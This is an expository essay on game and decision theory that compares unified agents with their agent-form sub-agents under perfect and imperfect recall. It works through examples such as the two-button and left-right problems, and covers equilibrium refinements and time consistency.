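# When Splitting One Decision Maker into Coordinated Sub-Agents Changes What It Chooses

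## One decision maker, two descriptions

Decision theory and game theory offer two ways to describe a decision maker who acts at several points. One is as a unified agent who picks a whole plan before acting. The other is as several sub-agents, each of which chooses at one decision point and takes the choices at all other points as given. Economists call these sub-agents "selves" and use them to model, for example, a person who draws up a savings plan this year and has to stick to it in later years.

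The two descriptions often predict the same behaviour. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, explain that modelling a problem piece by piece or as a whole makes no difference for a decision maker who forgets nothing, but that this equivalence fails when memory is imperfect. Computer scientists have since taken up the question because it also applies to systems other than individual people. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Imperfect-Recall Games*, point out that a team whose members can barely communicate has the same mathematical structure as a forgetful person. An AI agent that runs as several copies also has this structure if no copy knows what the others have just learned.

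### Trees, memory and plans

The two-button problem is a small example that illustrates most of the ideas. A decision maker presses one of two buttons, A or B, and later chooses between the same buttons again. Pressing A both times yields 2, pressing B both times yields 1, and pressing different buttons yields 0. At the second press, the decision maker has no information about which button it pressed first.

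Game theorists draw such a problem as a decision tree, which starts from a single point, branches at every choice or chance event, and ends in payoffs. The two-button tree has one decision point for the first press, two for the second (one after A, one after B) and four endings. The two later points form an information set, a group of decision points that the chooser cannot tell apart when it acts. The chooser knows the whole tree and knows that it is making the second press, but not which button it pressed first, so no plan can make the second press depend on the first. A plan names one action for each information set, so there are four plans: A then A, A then B, B then A, and B then B.

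Perfect recall means that the chooser always remembers what it knew and did earlier. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the formal test. Each decision point has a record that lists, in order, the information sets the chooser met on the way there and the actions it took. The chooser has perfect recall if all points in the same information set have the same record. The two-button problem fails this test because its two later points share an information set, but one has A on its record and the other has B. If a lamp stayed lit over the first button pressed, the two later points would be in separate information sets and the problem would pass.

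A chooser who fails the test has imperfect recall. An especially awkward kind is absentmindedness, in which the chooser can reach the same information set twice in one run, like a driver who cannot tell the second motorway exit from the first. Harold Kuhn's 1953 paper, which gave the tree model its standard form, excluded this case by definition, but John Isbell allowed it four years later.

A chooser may also randomise. A mixed strategy randomly selects a complete plan at the start. For example, tossing one coin and pressing A twice on heads or B twice on tails gives an average payoff of 1.5. A behavioural strategy randomises separately at each decision point. Tossing a fresh coin before each press makes all four combinations equally likely and lowers the average payoff to 0.75. Kuhn proved that with perfect recall, every mixed strategy has a behavioural counterpart that gives each ending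 the same probability. Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation*, restate the theorem and note that it fails under imperfect recall. In the coin example, the second press can reliably match the first only if it depends on the first toss, which the chooser has forgotten. In their 2024 paper, Tewolde and colleagues leave mixed strategies aside for this reason, since the single draw would act as a form of memory.

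A single decision maker loses nothing by the restriction if there is no absentmindedness. Hillas and Kvasov note in *Backward Induction in Games Without Perfect Recall* that some plan without randomness is then at least as good as every randomised one. Here that plan is choosing A both times. It is the optimal plan, meaning the one allowed by the information sets that has the highest expected payoff, judged before anything happens.

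### From one player to several

The agent form replaces the single decision maker with a group of players, one for each of the decision maker's information sets in the tree. Everything else stays the same. At every ending, each new player receives the full payoff that the original decision maker would have received, not a share of it. If the original problem has several players, the agent form splits each of them in the same way and gives each new player the payoffs of the player it came from.

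The two-button problem has two information sets, so its agent form has two players. Neither sees the other's press, and both receive the payoff in the table.

| | Second presses A | Second presses B |
|---|---|---|
| **First presses A** | 2 | 0 |
| **First presses B** | 0 | 1 |

In the normal form, each player picks a complete plan at once. The two-button problem then has one player and four plans worth 2, 0, 0 and 1, the same numbers as in the table. The unified agent can switch from any of these plans to any other, whereas a sub-agent can change only its own press, so it can move along a row or down a column of the table but not diagonally. This difference grows with the size of the problem. With twenty information sets and two actions at each, the unified agent has 1,048,576 plans to choose from, while the agent form has twenty players with two actions each.

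Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, trace this construction to Kuhn's 1953 paper. According to Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier (2021), in *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form*, Kuhn mentioned agents, one for each information set, to "personalize the interpretation", and the notion was not central to his theory. It became more important with Selten (1975), who in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* wanted to exclude equilibria that rest on unreasonable behaviour in parts of a game that play never reaches. The normal form hides such behaviour, so he introduced an "agent normal form" as a more adequate representation. Etessami (2014), in *The complexity of computing a (quasi-)perfect equilibrium*, points out that the two forms of one game need not have the same Nash equilibria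 (combinations of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone). Selten had games with perfect recall in mind and, by Etessami's account, regarded games without it as misspecified. Piccione and Rubinstein, and later Lambert and colleagues, applied the idea to games without perfect recall.

Economists arrived at the idea of multiple selves differently. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, considered a person who plans his consumption and is free to revise the plan later. Unless he discounts all future pleasures at a constant rate, he will want to abandon today's best plan tomorrow, even though he has learned nothing new. "The individual over time is an infinity of individuals", Strotz wrote. These selves conflict because they disagree about what is worth having, a disagreement that the sub-agents of the agent form do not have.

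In that respect they are closer to Isbell's 1957 reading. Piccione and Rubinstein report that Isbell took the forgetful decision maker to be an organisation whose many members share the same interests and act at different moments. The organisation "forgets" because its members communicate badly or because it has to keep their instructions simple. Together, these instructions form a plan. Carminati and colleagues apply the same correspondence to card games, treating a bridge partnership as one player with imperfect recall who forgets the first partner's cards whenever the second partner moves.

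### When both press B

A multiselves equilibrium is a plan from which no sub-agent can gain by changing its own choice alone, or equivalently, a Nash equilibrium of the agent form. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) explains the concept with the idea that a player at one information set has no influence over what she does at the others.

Pressing A twice meets this condition, since either sub-agent would cut the payoff from 2 to 0 by switching. Pressing B twice meets it too, because a sub-agent that expects the other to press B gets 1 by pressing B and 0 by pressing A. The unified agent would reject this second plan because it can compare the two plans, and pressing A twice yields 2 instead of 1. Neither sub-agent can act on that comparison, because each controls only one press. Piccione and Rubinstein analyse a problem with the same structure and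 also find that the optimal plan survives the division into selves, but so does an inferior one.

A little algebra gives the complete list of equilibria. Let *p* be the probability that the first sub-agent presses A, and *q* the probability that the second does. The expected payoff is

*U*(*p*, *q*) = 2*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = *p*(3*q* − 1) + (1 − *q*).

The first sub-agent controls only *p*. It does best with *p* = 1 when *q* is above 1/3 and with *p* = 0 when *q* is below 1/3, and the same holds for the second sub-agent with *p* and *q* swapped. So there are three equilibria: A twice, worth 2; B twice, worth 1; and one in which each sub-agent presses A with probability 1/3, worth only 2/3. The randomised equilibrium is fragile, because the slightest change in what one sub-agent expects of the other makes it prefer A or B. Pressing B twice is much more stable, because each sub-agent keeps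 to B unless it thinks the other will press A with a probability above 1/3. If the payoff for A twice rises from 2 to 100, that threshold falls to 1/101, but B twice is still an equilibrium and is now worth a hundredth of the optimum, so the possible loss has no upper limit as the payoff grows.

It seems right that no clear-headed person would press B twice here, since she can think the problem through and will reason the same way both times. Lambert and colleagues concede something similar when they mention a password game in which the multiselves approach fails to remove an arguably unrealistic equilibrium. The point applies less well to an organisation in Isbell's sense. A head office that writes the instructions for two branches acts as a unified agent and will order A twice. But if each branch reviews only its own practice, and both happen to have started with B, each will conclude at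 every review that B is the right choice.

Hillas and Kvasov make much the same distinction. They hold that the equilibria of the agent form are the appropriate solution if a player cannot coordinate what it does at different information sets. If it can, some of them are no longer equilibria. In a two-player game they adapt from Kuhn, one equilibrium of the agent form gives the forgetful player a payoff of 0. If the opponent's strategy stays fixed, changing one of that player's two choices yields −3/2, changing the other yields 0 again, and changing both yields 1/2.

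### Why the optimal plan is an equilibrium

If the sub-agents share the unified agent's payoffs and there is no absentmindedness, the optimal plan is always a multiselves equilibrium. This is why choosing A twice remained an equilibrium alongside choosing B twice.

A plan *b* = (*b*₁, …, *b*ₙ) has one entry for each information set, and *U*(*b*) is its expected payoff. Let *b\** be optimal, so that *U*(*b\**) ≥ *U*(*b*) for every plan *b*. Suppose one sub-agent changes its own entry in *b\** while all the other entries stay the same. The result still has one entry for each information set, so it is a plan the unified agent could have picked, and its payoff cannot exceed *U*(*b\**). Since *U* is also each sub-agent's own payoff, no sub-agent can gain by changing its entry alone.

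There is one possible gap. A sub-agent judges its choice at the moment of acting, whereas *U* measures payoffs from before the start. Without absentmindedness the two standpoints agree. A run then meets any given information set at most once, so the choice there affects neither the probability *r* of reaching it nor the payoffs of runs that miss it. The expected payoff splits into two parts:

*U*(*b*) = (contribution of the runs that miss the set) + *r* × (expected payoff once the run has reached it).

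When *r* is above zero, a change at that information set raises *U* exactly when it raises the expected payoff on arrival. When *r* is zero, *U* does not depend on the choice, so any choice passes the test, even one with a poor expected payoff on arrival.

The converse fails because the equilibrium condition only covers changes to one entry at a time. Getting from B twice to A twice requires changing both entries, and changing either one alone makes things worse.

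### Worse equilibria, or no optimal plan

Splitting a decision maker into sub-agents can thus change its behaviour while leaving the optimal plan intact. In the two-button problem, that plan is still an equilibrium, but the split adds at least one worse one. The sub-agents could solve this selection problem by communicating beforehand. Once each expects the other to choose A, neither has a reason to deviate, even though the payoffs are unchanged and no memory has been restored.

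The situation is different when splitting the decision maker makes the optimal plan unavailable. This can happen when the plan relies on a single coin toss, because each sub-agent then has to toss its own coin. The change makes no difference in the two-button problem, where the best plan needs no coin. It does matter in Tewolde and colleagues' example of a forgetful penalty taker, who must pick the same side twice without letting the goalkeeper predict which side it will be.

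The optimal plan may also remain available but become unstable, because the decision maker prefers to depart from it partway through. The two conditions in the proof indicate where this can happen. Strotz's saver abandons his plan because his later selves do not share the earlier self's payoffs. The absentminded driver's information sets do not allow a plan that changes course at only one exit, so the proof does not cover that change, and whether he prefers it depends on what he assumes he does at the other exit. Piccione and Rubinstein add a case without absentmindedness, in which a decision maker learns the outcome of a chance event and will forget it before his last choice. On learning it, he would like to change his present choice and his last one together. No single sub-agent can make both changes, so the optimal plan is still a multiselves equilibrium. However, it is unstable if he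 believes, when he reconsiders, that he can rewrite the rest of the plan.

Letting the sub-agents communicate beforehand does not resolve these cases. Strotz's saver needs a way to bind himself, such as a savings contract with a penalty, and the penalty kicker needs to remember how the coin landed.

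## With full memory: when the split is harmless, and two exceptions

In the two-button problem, dividing the decision maker into sub-agents added an inferior equilibrium in which both press B. If a lamp stays lit over the first button pressed, the decision maker has perfect recall, and sub-agents who choose well at every information set can no longer end up in that equilibrium. The same holds for any finite decision problem with perfect recall, with two exceptions: sub-agents may choose badly at information sets that the plan never reaches, and they may allow for one another's mistakes in a way that a unified agent would not.

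### Working back from the end

With the lamp, the problem has three information sets: the first press, the second press with the lamp over A, and the second press with the lamp over B. Backward induction starts with the second press. If the lamp is over A, the better choice is A, which yields 2 rather than 0. If the lamp is over B, the better choice is B, which yields 1 rather than 0. The first press is therefore a choice between 2 and 1, so the decision maker presses A.

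Three comparisons were enough to find the best of eight plans. With twenty two-action information sets, twenty comparisons replace a search through more than a million plans. The method dates to Kuhn (1953). In finite games where every player sees all earlier moves, it yields exactly the subgame-perfect equilibria. These are equilibria of the whole game that are also equilibria in every part that could be a game of its own. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger (2015) describe the equivalence between the method and subgame perfection as essentially a "one-shot deviation principle".

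That principle also covers information sets with several points, but the chooser then needs beliefs, which assign a probability to each point. A plan is sequentially rational if, at every information set, including those the plan never reaches, no other way of continuing has a higher expected payoff given the beliefs there. Checking this directly would mean comparing every possible continuation. With perfect recall and consistent beliefs, the one-step deviation result allows each choice to be checked on its own while the rest of the plan stays fixed. If no sub-agent can improve on its choice at its own information set, the whole plan is optimal.

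### Why single changes are enough

Ray, in *More on The One-Shot Deviation Principle*, credits the idea to David Blackwell's 1965 work on dynamic programming and gives a short proof for a single decision maker. Suppose a plan passes every one-step check, but some rival plan has a higher payoff. From the last point where the rival departs from the original, the two plans differ in only one choice. The original choice passed its check, so restoring it cannot lower the rival's payoff. The rival now has one fewer departure and still beats the original. Repeating this eventually leaves a rival with a single departure that beats the original, which contradicts the assumption that the original passed every check.

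The proof works only if the number of departures is finite. For example, someone might receive 1 for working every day forever and 0 otherwise. If they plan never to work, no finite number of changes to the plan helps, but changing every day's choice would raise the payoff to 1. Ray excludes such cases by assuming that choices in the distant future make little difference to the payoff, as they do when the decision maker discounts later rewards.

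Perfect recall enters the proof through beliefs. The probability of reaching a point *h* is *c*(*h*) × *n*(*h*), where *c*(*h*) is the probability of the chooser's own earlier actions on the way there and *n*(*h*) is the probability of everything else, such as chance events. The belief in *h* is its share of the total for the information set:

belief in *h* = *c*(*h*) *n*(*h*) / Σ *c*(*h*′) *n*(*h*′),

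where the sum runs over all points *h*′ in the set. With perfect recall, all these points have the same record of the chooser's own actions, so *c* is the same for all of them and cancels out. The belief then depends only on *n*. The chooser can therefore judge a late choice in the same way whichever earlier choices the rival plan has changed.

Without the lamp, this step fails. The second sub-agent's belief that the first press was A equals the probability of pressing A first under the plan. Under "B twice" that probability is 0, so B passes its check. But that belief is wrong under the rival plan "A twice", where changing the second press back to B would cut the payoff from 2 to 0.

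The sub-agents' beliefs also matter at decision points that the plan never reaches. Suppose a fair coin has been tossed, but the chooser can't see the result. The chooser can stop and receive 1, or continue and bet on the coin. A correct bet on heads pays 3, a correct bet on tails pays 1, and a wrong bet pays nothing. The best plan is to continue and bet on heads, which is worth 1.5 on average. Now consider the plan "stop, but bet on tails if the bet ever comes up". Suppose the betting sub-agent believes, for no reason, that the coin shows tails with probability 0.9. It values a bet on tails at 0.9 and a bet on heads at 0.3, so it would bet on tails. The first sub-agent believes the coin is fair, so it expects only 0.5 from continuing with a bet on tails, and it stops. Each sub-agent's choice is best given its own beliefs, but the plan is worth only 1 instead of 1.5.

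Bayes' rule gives no belief for the betting stage because this plan reaches it with probability zero. Consistency requires a belief of one half there, which is what *n* alone implies. David Kreps and Robert Wilson, who introduced sequential equilibrium in 1982, obtained such beliefs by giving every action a small positive probability, applying Bayes' rule, and letting those probabilities shrink to zero. Hendon, Jacobsen and Sloth (1992) found that a weak consistency condition is enough for the one-step result. Their paper, *The One-Deviation Principle for Sequential Rationality*, appeared in a journal in 1996 as *The One-Shot-Deviation Principle for Sequential Rationality*.

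The result also tolerates small errors. Lambert and colleagues prove a version in which each choice may fall short of the best one by up to ε, measured on arrival at its information set. At the last decision in a run, the total shortfall is at most ε. One decision earlier, it is at most ε plus an average of the later shortfalls, and so on back to the start. If no run contains more than *m* decisions, the whole plan is within *m*ε of the optimum. With twenty decisions per run and an error of at most 0.01 at each, the plan loses at most 0.2, even if the tree has thousands of information sets. No such bound holds without perfect recall. When both sub-agents press B and there is no lamp, neither makes an error by its own standard, but the plan still falls short by 1.

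All of this assumes that the decision maker maximises expected payoff. Huntley and Troffaes (2011), in *Subtree Perfectness, Backward Induction, and Normal-Extensive Form Equivalence*, consider decision makers who may follow other rules. In their example, someone can take scones or move on to a choice between cake and ice cream. This person initially plans to decline the scones and have ice cream, but might choose cake if scones had never been offered. A rule that minimises regret can produce this pattern, because regret depends on the other options in the problem. The best choice at a late stage then depends on the larger problem around it, so the step-by-step solution can differ from the best whole plan, although the two agree under expected utility.

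### Branches the plan never reaches

Multiselves equilibrium is a weaker condition than sequential rationality, because it accepts any choice at an information set that the plan never reaches.

In the problem with the lamp, the plan "press B first, then press B wherever the lamp is" yields 1. If the first sub-agent switches to A, the second still presses B and the payoff falls to 0. Switching to A when the lamp is over B also lowers the payoff to 0. Pressing B when the lamp is over A is a poor choice, but changing it makes no difference because the lamp is never over A under this plan. No sub-agent can raise the payoff by changing its choice alone, so the plan is an equilibrium even though the decision maker remembers everything.

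The lamp removes the randomised equilibrium worth 2/3. If the first sub-agent gave both buttons positive probability, both later information sets would be reached, each later sub-agent would match the first press, and the first would then strictly prefer A to randomising. But the equilibrium in which the first sub-agent presses B remains as long as it expects that pressing A would be followed by another A with probability at most one half.

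Lambert and colleagues give an even smaller example. The decision maker can stop and receive 1, or continue to a choice between 2 and 0. In the agent form, stopping is an equilibrium if the plan is to choose 0 after continuing. A firm can get stuck this way if it stays out of a market because its instructions for operating there are bad, and never corrects those instructions because it only reviews procedures in use.

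Because of these unreached branches, better memory can even create a bad equilibrium. Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024), in *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, describe a one-person problem with two successive choices between L and R. Without recall, the decision maker cannot remember the first choice when making the second, and the only multiselves equilibrium is to choose L both times, which yields 1. Perfect recall splits the second information set in two, one for each first choice. Choosing L both times is still optimal, but there is now another equilibrium in which the decision maker chooses R and then L, while planning to choose R if the first choice had been L. This equilibrium yields only ε, which can be arbitrarily close to zero.

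Payoffs of 1 for L then L, ε for R then L, and 0 for the other two endings have this effect. Without memory, the second sub-agent prefers L because R yields 0 after either first choice, so the first sub-agent also chooses L. With memory, the second sub-agent can choose L after R and R after L. The first sub-agent then chooses R, since L would yield 0. Because L is never chosen first, the second sub-agent gains nothing by changing its response to L. The value of recall, which is the payoff with perfect recall divided by the payoff without it, is ε in this worst equilibrium, although memory has not made the best plan any worse.

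Berker and colleagues regard this as a pathology, since a single decision maker can always ignore what it remembers. To remove it, they use a stricter equilibrium concept proposed by Lambert and colleagues and add a similar one of their own, EDT-Nash equilibrium. The two concepts differ in how they treat repeated visits to the same information set, so they coincide without absentmindedness.

EDT-Nash equilibrium tests a plan by approaching it through a sequence of plans *π*₁, *π*₂, …, each of which gives every action a positive probability. For each plan *π*ₖ in the sequence and each information set *I*, the condition is

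(gain in expected payoff from changing the choice at *I*) / (probability of reaching *I*) ≤ *ε*ₖ,

where *ε*ₖ shrinks to zero. The division is essential. Suppose the plan in the lamp problem presses A first with a small probability δ, and presses A again after that with a small probability η. Always pressing A after A would raise the expected payoff by 2δ(1 − η). This gain vanishes as δ shrinks, so an undivided test would miss the error. Divided by δ, the probability of getting there, the gain is 2(1 − η), which stays close to 2. The plan that presses B throughout therefore fails.

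A plan also passes if it gives every point in the tree the same probability as some plan that meets the condition. "Press A both times, and press A even if the lamp is over B" passes because its one bad choice has no effect on what happens. With a single decision maker and perfect recall, the plans that pass are exactly the optimal ones, and gaining perfect recall can no longer lower the payoff.

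This protection depends on restoring the whole memory. Berker and colleagues give an example in which the only EDT-Nash equilibrium is to play L. When the decision maker regains only part of its memory, a second, worse EDT-Nash equilibrium appears, in which it plays R at both of two information sets. Lambert and colleagues call their own version "somewhat contrived". It combines a test of single choices with Nash equilibrium, which compares whole plans from the start, and they think the two don't fit together naturally.

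### When hands tremble

Selten handled unreached branches by supposing that players occasionally make mistakes. In his trembling-hand test, every available action has at least a small probability, and players choose as well as they can given these mistakes. The plans that remain as mistakes become rarer and rarer are called perfect. Etessami uses an equivalent version by Roger Myerson, in which any action with a probability above ε must be a best reply to what everyone is doing, including mistakes.

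In the normal form, a slip means picking the wrong complete plan at the start and then carrying it out faithfully. In the agent form, it means taking the wrong action at one information set, independently of slips at other information sets.

In the agent form, slips solve the problem of unreached branches by giving every information set a positive probability of being reached, so a bad choice at any of them lowers the expected payoff. Selten proved that with compulsory slips and perfect recall, a plan is best as a whole if each single choice in it is best. In the lamp problem, the lamp is now occasionally over A, and the sub-agent there must press A whenever it does not slip. The first sub-agent then prefers A too.

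But the slips can also eliminate plans that a unified agent would accept. Suppose a decision maker can exit and receive 1, or continue and then choose between 1 and 0. A unified agent would accept either exiting or continuing and then choosing 1, since both yield 1. But if the second sub-agent slips with probability δ, continuing is worth only 1 − δ, so the first sub-agent must exit, no matter how small δ is.

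In the normal form, both options are acceptable. The plan "continue, then choose 1" gives a payoff of exactly 1 if the decision maker picks it, because slips happen only when picking a plan, not when carrying it out. The plan "exit, and choose 0 after continuing" also gives 1, so the normal-form test accepts it too, even though it includes a bad choice on a branch the plan never reaches. Selten wanted to exclude such choices.

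Eric van Damme proposed a compromise, quasi-perfect equilibrium, in *A relation between perfect equilibria in extensive form games and proper equilibria* (1984). Each sub-agent allows for slips by other players but assumes that its own player will choose as well as possible from then on. The first sub-agent therefore values continuing at 1 and may continue or not, while the second must still choose 1.

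| Plan | Payoff | Normal-form perfect | Agent-form perfect | Quasi-perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Exit; would choose 1** | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Exit; would choose 0** | 1 | Yes | No | No |
| **Continue, choose 1** | 1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Continue, choose 0** | 0 | No | No | No |

Van Damme also showed that a suitable test of whole plans can ensure good behaviour at every step. The test is Myerson's proper equilibrium, which is defined on the normal form and requires worse mistakes to be much rarer than less harmful ones. In the exit problem, "continue, then choose 0" must be much rarer than "continue, then choose 1", so a decision maker who continues by accident will almost certainly choose 1. Van Damme proved that a proper equilibrium leads to quasi-perfect behaviour in every game tree with that normal form. The converse is false, and *Perfect and Proper Equilibria* (1996) gives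 a counterexample, an equilibrium that is quasi-perfect in every such tree but not proper.

### Two voters and a simple task

In the exit problem, every plan that is perfect in the agent form is also perfect in the normal form and quasi-perfect. In 1995, Jean-François Mertens used a voting game to show that this need not hold with more than one player.

Two people vote in secret on which of them should carry out a simple task. Both receive 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. If both vote for the same person, that person does it. If each votes for himself, a random draw picks one of them, and that person does not learn that there was a draw. If each votes for the other, an outsider who never fails does the task.

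A voter who trusts himself to do the task properly has no reason to vote for the other. If the other has voted for him, the task succeeds either way, since he or the outsider will do it. If the other has voted for himself, a voter who also votes for himself has at least a 50% chance of being drawn to do the task. If he votes for the other instead, the other does the task and might fail. Voting for himself and doing the task properly is therefore never worse than voting for the other and sometimes better, which means it weakly dominates voting for the other. Both vote for themselves in the only quasi-perfect equilibrium, which is also the only normal-form perfect equilibrium.

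In the agent form, each voter also has to consider his own mistakes. Suppose the first voter would fail at the task 1% of the time and the second 2%. If both vote for themselves, the task fails 1.5% of the time. If the second votes for the first instead, it fails only 1% of the time, so he switches. With the percentages reversed, the first voter would switch. If the two are equally unreliable, a voter still prefers to switch when there is a small chance that the other has voted for him, because switching would then bring in the outsider. At least one voter therefore always gives up the dominant plan, so no agent-form perfect equilibrium is quasi-perfect.

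Etessami points out that, because of this example, no concept that includes only equilibria passing both tests can include at least one in every game. The conflict depends on ties, however. If continuing in the exit problem gave a payoff of 1.001 instead of 1, continuing would be better for any sufficiently small δ. Etessami notes that the agent-form perfect, quasi-perfect and sequential equilibria are the same when payoffs have no such ties, but that many natural games do have them.

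### Should an agent fear its own later errors?

Mertens preferred quasi-perfect equilibrium, partly because of the voting game. A test that rejects a dominant plan because of errors whose probability shrinks to zero seems to give those errors too much weight. The agent-form test also requires both voters to use the same set of error rates, so they must agree on which of them is more likely to slip, even though each might reasonably consider himself the more reliable.

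The opposing argument is that a sub-agent does not control what its successor does. In the exit problem, exiting guarantees the first sub-agent 1, while continuing yields 1 or 0 depending on its successor's choice, so continuing is weakly dominated from its position. Blume and Meier (2019), in *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium*, point out that agent-form perfect equilibria can be weakly dominated when one compares whole plans, and quasi-perfect equilibria can be weakly dominated when one compares the choices of separate sub-agents. They propose a refinement that avoids both problems and is, as far as they know, the only one to do so.

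Caution is clearly right if the mistakes are real and not just a device for testing plans. If the decision maker in the exit problem slips once in a hundred times, continuing is worth 0.99, and exiting would be better even if it paid only 0.995. A unified agent that knew its error rate would reach the same conclusion. The slips can then go into the tree as chance events after each choice. If the decision maker still remembers everything, the one-step result applies to the new tree, and the sub-agents and the unified agent agree again.

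## Forgetting between steps

The one-step result fails once a decision maker loses information between steps, even if its plan reaches every information set and nobody makes a mistake. In the two-button problem, the decision maker forgot its own action but still wanted to follow the optimal plan at every step. Forgetting the outcome of a chance event can cause more trouble, because the decision maker may want to abandon the optimal plan partway through.

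### The left-right problem

Chance selects left or right with equal probability. The decision maker sees the result and either stops or continues to a last step. By that step it has forgotten the result, and it chooses between L and R.

| | Stop | Go on, pick L | Go on, pick R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **After left** | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| **After right** | 1 | 0 | 3 |

The problem has the same structure as an example by Piccione and Rubinstein. In *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall*, Halpern and Pass (2022) call their version the "match-nature" game, because anyone who goes on does best by matching the chance move. A decision maker with full memory would always go on and match, for a payoff of 3. Without that memory, the optimal plan is to stop after left, go on after right, and then pick R, for an expected payoff of (2 + 3)/2 = 2.5.

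Now take the plan "go on after left, stop after right, pick L at the last step". It yields (3 + 1)/2 = 2, but no sub-agent can improve it alone:

- After left, going on leads to L and yields 3, while stopping yields 2.
- After right, stopping yields 1, while going on leads to L and yields 0.
- At the last step, which this plan reaches only after left, L yields 3 and R yields 0.

Each sub-agent strictly prefers its own choice, so the result does not depend on ties. Two sub-agents acting together could not improve it either, since changing any two of the three choices lowers the payoff to 1 or 1.5. Only changing all three at once leads to the optimal plan. *Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games* (Čermák, Bošanský and Pěchouček, 2016) gives a similar example in which choosing well at each information set can yield 2, while the best plan yields just under 2.5.

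The problem comes from the last sub-agent's belief. If the decision maker continues with probability *g* after left and *k* after right, the last sub-agent should assign probability *g*/(*g* + *k*) to chance having picked left. This is 1 under the inferior plan and 0 under the optimal one. The one-step proof relied on the value of late choices not depending on which earlier choices a rival plan had changed. But here, putting L back into the optimal plan cuts its payoff from 2.5 to 1.

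Another set of equilibria is worth 1.5. If the last sub-agent picks L with probability 2/3, continuing is worth 2 after left and 1 after right, the same as stopping, so both earlier sub-agents are indifferent. In one of these equilibria, both always stop.

### Wanting to change the plan

A multiselves equilibrium only has to withstand changes to a single choice. Piccione and Rubinstein also consider a decision maker who can rewrite the whole remainder of the plan. They call a plan *b* time consistent if, at every information set it reaches, no other plan *b*′ promises more from there on:

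Σ *μ*(*h*) *U*(*b* | *h*) ≥ Σ *μ*(*h*) *U*(*b*′ | *h*).

The sums run over the points *h* in the information set, *μ*(*h*) is the belief in *h* that follows from *b*, and *U*(*b* | *h*) is the expected payoff of following *b* from *h* onwards.

The optimal plan in the left-right problem fails this test. If chance picks left, the plan is to stop and take 2. But at that point the decision maker would rather go on and have its later self pick L, for a payoff of 3. Before chance moved, this change looked bad because it would raise the payoff after left from 2 to 3 but lower the payoff after right from 3 to 0. Once the decision maker knows that chance picked left, that loss can no longer occur.

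No other plan passes either. After left, the decision maker wants the last choice to be L, and after right it wants R, but the last step is a single information set, so the same rule must apply in both cases. Unlike Strotz's saver, this decision maker has the same preferences throughout, and the plan already allowed for what it learns.

According to Piccione and Rubinstein, a complete model therefore has to specify when the decision maker decides and what it can still change later. If it could wait to see the outcome of the chance move before deciding on the last step, and then stick to that decision, it would earn 3.

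They also show that a time-consistent plan can be inferior. Suppose someone walks past a red door and a blue door in random order, and cannot tell at either door whether it is the first. Entering the first door yields 3, entering the second yields 0, and passing both yields 2. The best plan is to enter whichever door comes up, which always yields 3. But someone who plans to pass both doors will think that the door they are at is equally likely to be the first or the second. They therefore expect only 1.5 from entering, so they keep walking and receive 2.

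### Which kinds of forgetting are harmless

Under Piccione and Rubinstein's Proposition 2, the optimal plans and the time-consistent plans are the same if there is no absentmindedness and, whenever the paths to two points in one information set separate at a chance move, the decision maker has met the same information sets along both paths. Kline (2005), in *Imperfect recall and the relationships between solution concepts in extensive games*, describes a player who meets this condition as one who recalls everything he observed but may forget what he did.

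The two-button problem meets the condition because it has no chance moves. Pressing A twice is time consistent, but pressing B twice is not, because at the first press the decision maker would rather switch both presses to A. The left-right problem violates the condition because the two paths to the last step separate at a chance move, and one passes through the information set "left" while the other passes through "right".

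To see why the condition works, suppose someone partway through an optimal plan finds a better way to finish it. The new ending can conflict with the old plan only at a later information set that other paths also reach. Under the condition, those paths branch off at one of the decision maker's own choices, and a plan without randomness follows only one branch. The new ending therefore fits into a complete plan available at the start, so the original plan was not optimal. In the left-right problem, the paths branch off at a chance move, so both can occur under the same plan, and the last choice would have to be L on one path and R on the other.

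In *Minimum memory for equivalence between ex ante optimality and time-consistency* (2002), Kline found that A-loss recall is the weakest memory condition that makes optimality and time consistency equivalent. A-loss recall allows a player to forget an observation only if the loss can be traced to forgetting one of his own actions. Formally, any two points in an information set must either follow the same sequence of the player's own actions or follow different actions at some earlier information set. Whenever a player's memory fails this condition, the equivalence breaks for some payoffs.

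For example, suppose a walker takes either the coast path or the hill path to a place where chance sets the weather, and she doesn't know the weather when she sets out or on the way. Only the coast path passes a lighthouse, where she can stop for lunch. On arrival she has forgotten the path, the lighthouse and the lunch. This breaks Piccione and Rubinstein's condition but satisfies Kline's, because all she has forgotten follows from her own choices. If she knows her plan, she can work out which path she took, but she could not use it to work out the outcome of a chance event.

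Čermák and colleagues prove the closely related result that, under A-loss recall, restoring a player's full memory adds nothing to what plans without randomness can achieve. A single decision maker therefore gets the same optimal payoff with or without the lost memories. In the two-button problem, for example, that payoff is 2 either way. In the left-right problem, however, perfect recall raises the optimal payoff from 2.5 to 3, so the value of recall is 3 / 2.5 = 1.2.

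The two-button problem has A-loss recall, but pressing B twice is still a multiselves equilibrium, so Kline's result does not make the single-change test reliable. Ruling out this equilibrium requires letting the first sub-agent change the second press as well as its own.

### Passing on information or instructions

Whether a sub-agent has that power is disputed. Battigalli (1997), in *Dynamic Consistency and Imperfect Recall*, finds it hard to make sense of the decision maker going on after left and having its later self pick L. The later self cannot see a departure from the optimal plan. That plan reaches the last step only after right, so the later self will conclude that chance picked right, and will pick R. Going on after left would then yield 0. The same happens in a team where a second person makes the last choice, because that person would take being asked as a sign that chance picked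 right.

Battigalli therefore proposes constrained time consistency. At an information set that the plan reaches, the decision maker may change its present action and its choices at information sets that the plan would never reach. It must expect its later selves to follow the plan everywhere else. With perfect recall, this condition is equivalent to ordinary time consistency. With imperfect recall, every optimal plan satisfies the condition, but so do some inferior plans. The plan worth 2 in the left-right problem is one of them, because a later self who expects to act only after left would pick L even if the decision maker had continued after right.

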